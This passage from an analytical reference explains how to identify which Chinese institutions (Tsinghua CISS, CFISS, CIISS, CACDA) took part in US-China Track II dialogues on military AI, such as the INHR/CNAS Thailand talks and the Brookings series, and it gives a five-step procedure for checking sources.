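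The centre also held an online Track II dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, on 3 April 2025. Da chaired it with Rick Waters of Carnegie. According to Tsinghua CISS (2025), the sessions covered US-China cooperation and competition on AI, and the spread of AI to developing countries. Lu Chuanying, a non-resident fellow at the centre, said that developing countries want AI for economic development but often lack the means to manage its risks.

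## Working out which body took part in a dialogue

Both hosts of the Brookings dialogue publish notices about it, so its organizers are easy to identify. The hosts of other talks are harder to identify, because sometimes nobody names the Chinese side and sometimes a list of participants suggests the wrong institution.

### The Thailand talks

DefenseScoop's article on the May 2024 talks in Thailand does not name the convener or any Chinese institution. The convener was almost certainly INHR, a US-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva, working with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) describes an "INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue" mainly about the safety of military AI. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology in Thailand, in the United States and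 online.

This fits what the American participants told DefenseScoop. They planned to use the Thailand meeting to finalise standards for testing military AI, and then discuss AI's role in chemical and biological weapons. CNAS (2024) posted extracts from the article on its website on 20 May.

The testing standards came out that December. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts had discussed for nearly two years. The full paper, hosted by INHR, contains 22 recommended practices. For example, militaries should test an AI system in conditions as close as possible to those of its actual use, and keep testing it throughout its life.

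One of the practices closely matches the preview in DefenseScoop. The former US official had said that neither government would let the other investigate an accident involving its weapons, so the group wanted standards for what happens after an incident. The white paper recommends such standards for "high consequence incidents". *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a longer text, suggests what they might cover, including which incidents call for an investigation, whether it should stay within one country's jurisdiction, and how to protect classified information. The Thailand talks and the white paper very probably belong to one series, because they share a subject, a next topic and an unusual proposal.

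Neither text names the Chinese partner. The best clue comes from Founders Pledge, a non-profit funder that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a grant of €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks "organized by INHR and CACDA". CACDA is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that it held an online Track II dialogue on biosecurity with CACDA in April 2024.

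Founders Pledge adds that the anonymous official in DefenseScoop's article took part in the AI and biology talks it funds. CACDA therefore probably organised at least the biological part of the Thailand meeting on the Chinese side. It may have organised the work on testing weapons too, but no source says so.

CACDA is not one of the three bodies in this reference. The same list of grants includes CFISS for talks on nuclear risks with Pacific Forum, an American research institute, and lists the Brookings dialogue separately. CFISS and Tsinghua CISS are therefore less likely to be the unnamed partner in Thailand, though people from either could still have attended.

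One possible mistake is to take the meeting for a round of the Brookings dialogue. Both series bring retired American officials together with Chinese experts, and both spent time on what "autonomous weapons" means. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, recalled the two sides "talking past each other" until they put their definitions on paper, which could also describe the Brookings glossary. But the INHR/CNAS dialogue has a third, international group, with experts from countries including India, Russia and France. DefenseScoop's headline leaves this group out by calling the talks "US-China".

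Confusing the two dialogues would also give credit to the wrong people. A participant in the Thailand talks, which were part of the INHR series, told DefenseScoop that without Track II dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023. That claim is about Track II in general, so it isn't evidence of what Brookings and Tsinghua CISS achieved.

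The list of organisations that endorsed INHR's biological recommendations is another poor guide to who took part. It includes four from mainland China, among them the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, but not CIISS, CFISS or Tsinghua CISS. CACDA is also missing, as is CNAS, which co-hosts the dialogue but has a policy of not endorsing documents. An organisation can therefore take part without endorsing anything. The working group's members also attended as individuals, and INHR has circulated another version with a slightly different list.

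### The draft code of conduct

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva has published a draft code of conduct for military AI. It came out of a two-year consultation with Chinese, American and other experts. The Centre says their backgrounds included diplomacy, intelligence and weapons design, but names no Chinese institution.

The centre's four rounds of talks with Tsinghua CISS are not enough to conclude that Tsinghua CISS helped to write the code. CISS describes those rounds as a dialogue between Chinese and European experts, but the code's contributors included Americans and Latin Americans.

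The code more likely came from an earlier stage of the INHR series. When Shanahan joined that series around 2020, its participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The code and the later white paper are also introduced in nearly the same words, each as an attempt to find out whether experts could agree on principles for "weapons and related military systems with significant AI components". Even if the two documents share a history, the code's Chinese partner remains unknown.

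### CIISS in AI talks

CIISS has no documented role in AI dialogues. None of the accounts of AI talks from INHR, CNAS, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, Brookings or Tsinghua CISS names CIISS as a host or partner.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues focused on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, compared with more than 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. Its discussion of the eight does not mention CIISS, but it describes the participants as mainly foreign policy and military experts, so people with ties to CIISS could have been among them. The report also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, which makes it a weaker guide to military talks. Concordia AI's underlying database of dialogues is the best place to look for a counterexample.

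CIISS may still have taken part in an unannounced meeting, and its retired officers are plausible guests at a discussion of military AI. But a writer who states that CIISS attended a meeting needs a source that names CIISS, because a military subject alone is not enough evidence.

### "CISSP" in the Brookings transcript

The transcript of Brookings' January 2025 webinar gets the Tsinghua centre's abbreviation wrong. In Colin Kahl's opening remarks, it gives the centre's full name correctly but abbreviates it as "CISSP", then uses the correct "CISS" a paragraph later.

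According to a notice on the first page, software produced the transcript and staff had only minimally reviewed it. It has many similar errors, such as "track to" for "Track II" and "War Peace forum" for the World Peace Forum. The software may have substituted CISSP because it is a common abbreviation for a professional qualification in cybersecurity. A search for CISSP will return a great deal about that qualification and nothing about Tsinghua.

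The mistake could make a reader think Brookings had a second Chinese partner, especially as the webinar was partly about cybersecurity. Brookings' human-edited *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* settles the matter by calling the partner "Tsinghua CISS".

None of these accounts of AI talks can be shown to name one of the three bodies when another took part. The demonstrable errors are smaller, such as this misprint and Menegazzi's use of "CISS" for the foreign ministry's CIIS. Founders Pledge also calls DefenseScoop's anonymous source, a former official, "an official". Mistaking the Thailand talks for a Brookings round, or the draft code for a Tsinghua project, is a likely error, but none of these publications makes it.

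### Zhang Tuosheng's three institutions

People can be harder to place than organisations. Tsinghua CISS's staff page lists Zhang Tuosheng among its outside scholars as a research fellow at CFISS, but according to his profile on the same website, he left CFISS in 2021. In May 2023 China-US Focus, which publishes commentary from both countries, introduced him as principal researcher at the Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing, and a member of Tsinghua CISS's academic committee.

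The staff page may be out of date, or Zhang may have kept a title at the foundation after leaving his job. Someone who looked him up on that page after a meeting in 2023 could report that CFISS had attended. Because outside scholars link CFISS to the military, a later writer might describe the meeting as contact with the PLA. Someone who used China-US Focus instead would connect him with a private think tank.

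Lu Chuanying presents a similar problem. In July 2022 China-US Focus described him only as a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. At the Brookings webinar in 2025 he was listed first as a non-resident fellow of Tsinghua CISS and second by his Shanghai post. He spoke there as a member of the Tsinghua team, but at another event he might well represent the Shanghai Institutes.

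### The Geneva delegation

The delegation that Tsinghua CISS took to Geneva in June 2026 had seven members, and only three of them worked or studied at the centre. Tsinghua CISS lists these as Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and the doctoral researcher Zheng Lefeng. The others came from outside:

- Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law at China University of Political Science and Law;
- Qi Haotian of Peking University;
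- Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai;
- Zhang Ling, a former associate professor at the National Defense University.

The notice describes Zhang Ling's post at the National Defense University, which belongs to the PLA, as a former one, and gives no military rank or present employer. It therefore does not support the conclusion that the military sent a representative or that Tsinghua CISS is a military body. Somebody who used to work at a military university probably knows how the PLA thinks about a subject, but the past job is poor evidence that the PLA sent them.

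The notice also contains details about the delegation's relationship with the state. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed the members on official positions. At the United Nations consultations, Xiao drew on government documents to explain China's understanding of military AI terms. The delegation also held separate Track II meetings with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue on 17 June. These prepared for or followed up the centre's two regular dialogues, so they are not new series either.

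### A checking procedure

Five checks would have prevented most of these mistakes:

1. **Find the full English name.** An abbreviation such as "CISS" is not enough.
2. **Find the Chinese name.** Its last characters give the type of organisation.
3. **Read the convener's own page.** Journalists may leave out the partner or agree not to name it. Hosts often give it in full, as in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*, which names CFISS.
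4. **Check each person's post on the date of the meeting.** A current staff page may be wrong for an earlier year, and an individual's post does not make the employer a host.
5. **Compare the foreign partner with known pairings.** This can suggest an answer when the other checks fail, but it cannot confirm one.

| Foreign partner | Subject | Chinese body named | Source for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
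| Brookings | AI and national security | Tsinghua CISS | Both hosts |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | AI, between China and Europe | Tsinghua CISS | CISS |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | General security | CFISS | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| Pacific Forum | Nuclear risks | CFISS | Founders Pledge |
| INHR | One session on AI and biology | CACDA | Founders Pledge |
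| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Biosecurity | CACDA | NTI |
| Sasakawa Peace Foundation | Visits by military officers | CIISS | A personal blog |

A foreign organisation may have several Chinese partners, or may run a dialogue without any. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists a grant to CNAS for a Track II dialogue on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A reader who saw only "CNAS" and "Track II on AI" might mistake it for the Thailand series.

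When none of the checks reveals which body took part, the accurate wording is "Chinese experts". For the Thailand talks, a writer could add that CACDA organised a session on AI and biology with INHR.

### Whether the distinction matters

One could object that working out which body took part is wasted effort because every Chinese think tank has to follow the Party. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report for the German research institute MERICS, provides good support for this objection. It found that room for truly independent think tanks had become negligible under Xi Jinping. Even a private think tank must have a sponsor that reviews its staffing, seminars and foreign exchanges, and it can lose its legal registration if the sponsor withdraws. Think tanks also have to keep to official positions when they talk to foreigners, including at Track 1.5 and Track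 II meetings.

But the same report separates think tanks by how close they are to the state. "Official" ones are units of the Party or government. They have the most direct influence on policy and are the most tightly controlled. "Semi-official" ones belong to public bodies such as universities and have more freedom to choose their research. "Civil" ones belong to no public body, have the least influence, and may struggle to get data.

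Tsinghua CISS fits the semi-official type, and Grünberg and Stec cite Grandview as an example of the civil type. Zhang Tuosheng's move from CFISS to Grandview may therefore have changed which government officials he could easily reach, even if his views stayed the same.

CIISS and CFISS are harder to classify because their own descriptions would make them civil bodies, but both reportedly have military ties. Legal status can mislead in other cases too. Grünberg and Stec warn that the Center for China and Globalization, a private think tank that stresses its independence, may have links to the Party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates people outside the Party.

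Grünberg and Stec also warn against painting every Chinese scholar with a "single party-state brush". One of their examples is Zhou Bo, a former PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua CISS, who has written in foreign newspapers that China is restraining Russia over Ukraine. This differs in tone from Beijing's political support for Moscow. Zhou may believe it, or the authorities may tolerate or even arrange such views because they reassure foreigners. Grünberg and Stec think a deliberate message is more likely when the writing is aimed at a foreign audience. Neither Zhou's university post nor his military background settles which explanation is right.

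The objection is therefore much stronger about what Chinese participants will say in a formal session than about who hears about the meeting afterwards. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect participants to brief their governments, and Founders Pledge advises funders to ask whether a convener can reach decision-makers. By that test, the choice of partner matters a good deal. An American who wants the PLA to understand a proposal for investigating weapons accidents would have reason to prefer a body with military ties. Someone working on shared definitions might do better with Tsinghua CISS, given its work on the glossaries.

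In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, an analyst's guide to China's AI bureaucracy, Sheehan likewise bases his advice on the topic, because organisations differ in their strengths. He cautions that outsiders find the internal politics hard to understand, so parts of his guide are informed speculation. The same caution applies to CIISS and CFISS, whose present supervisors are unknown. Their names suggest where a message might go, but a foreign partner would need evidence from the meetings to know whether it arrived.
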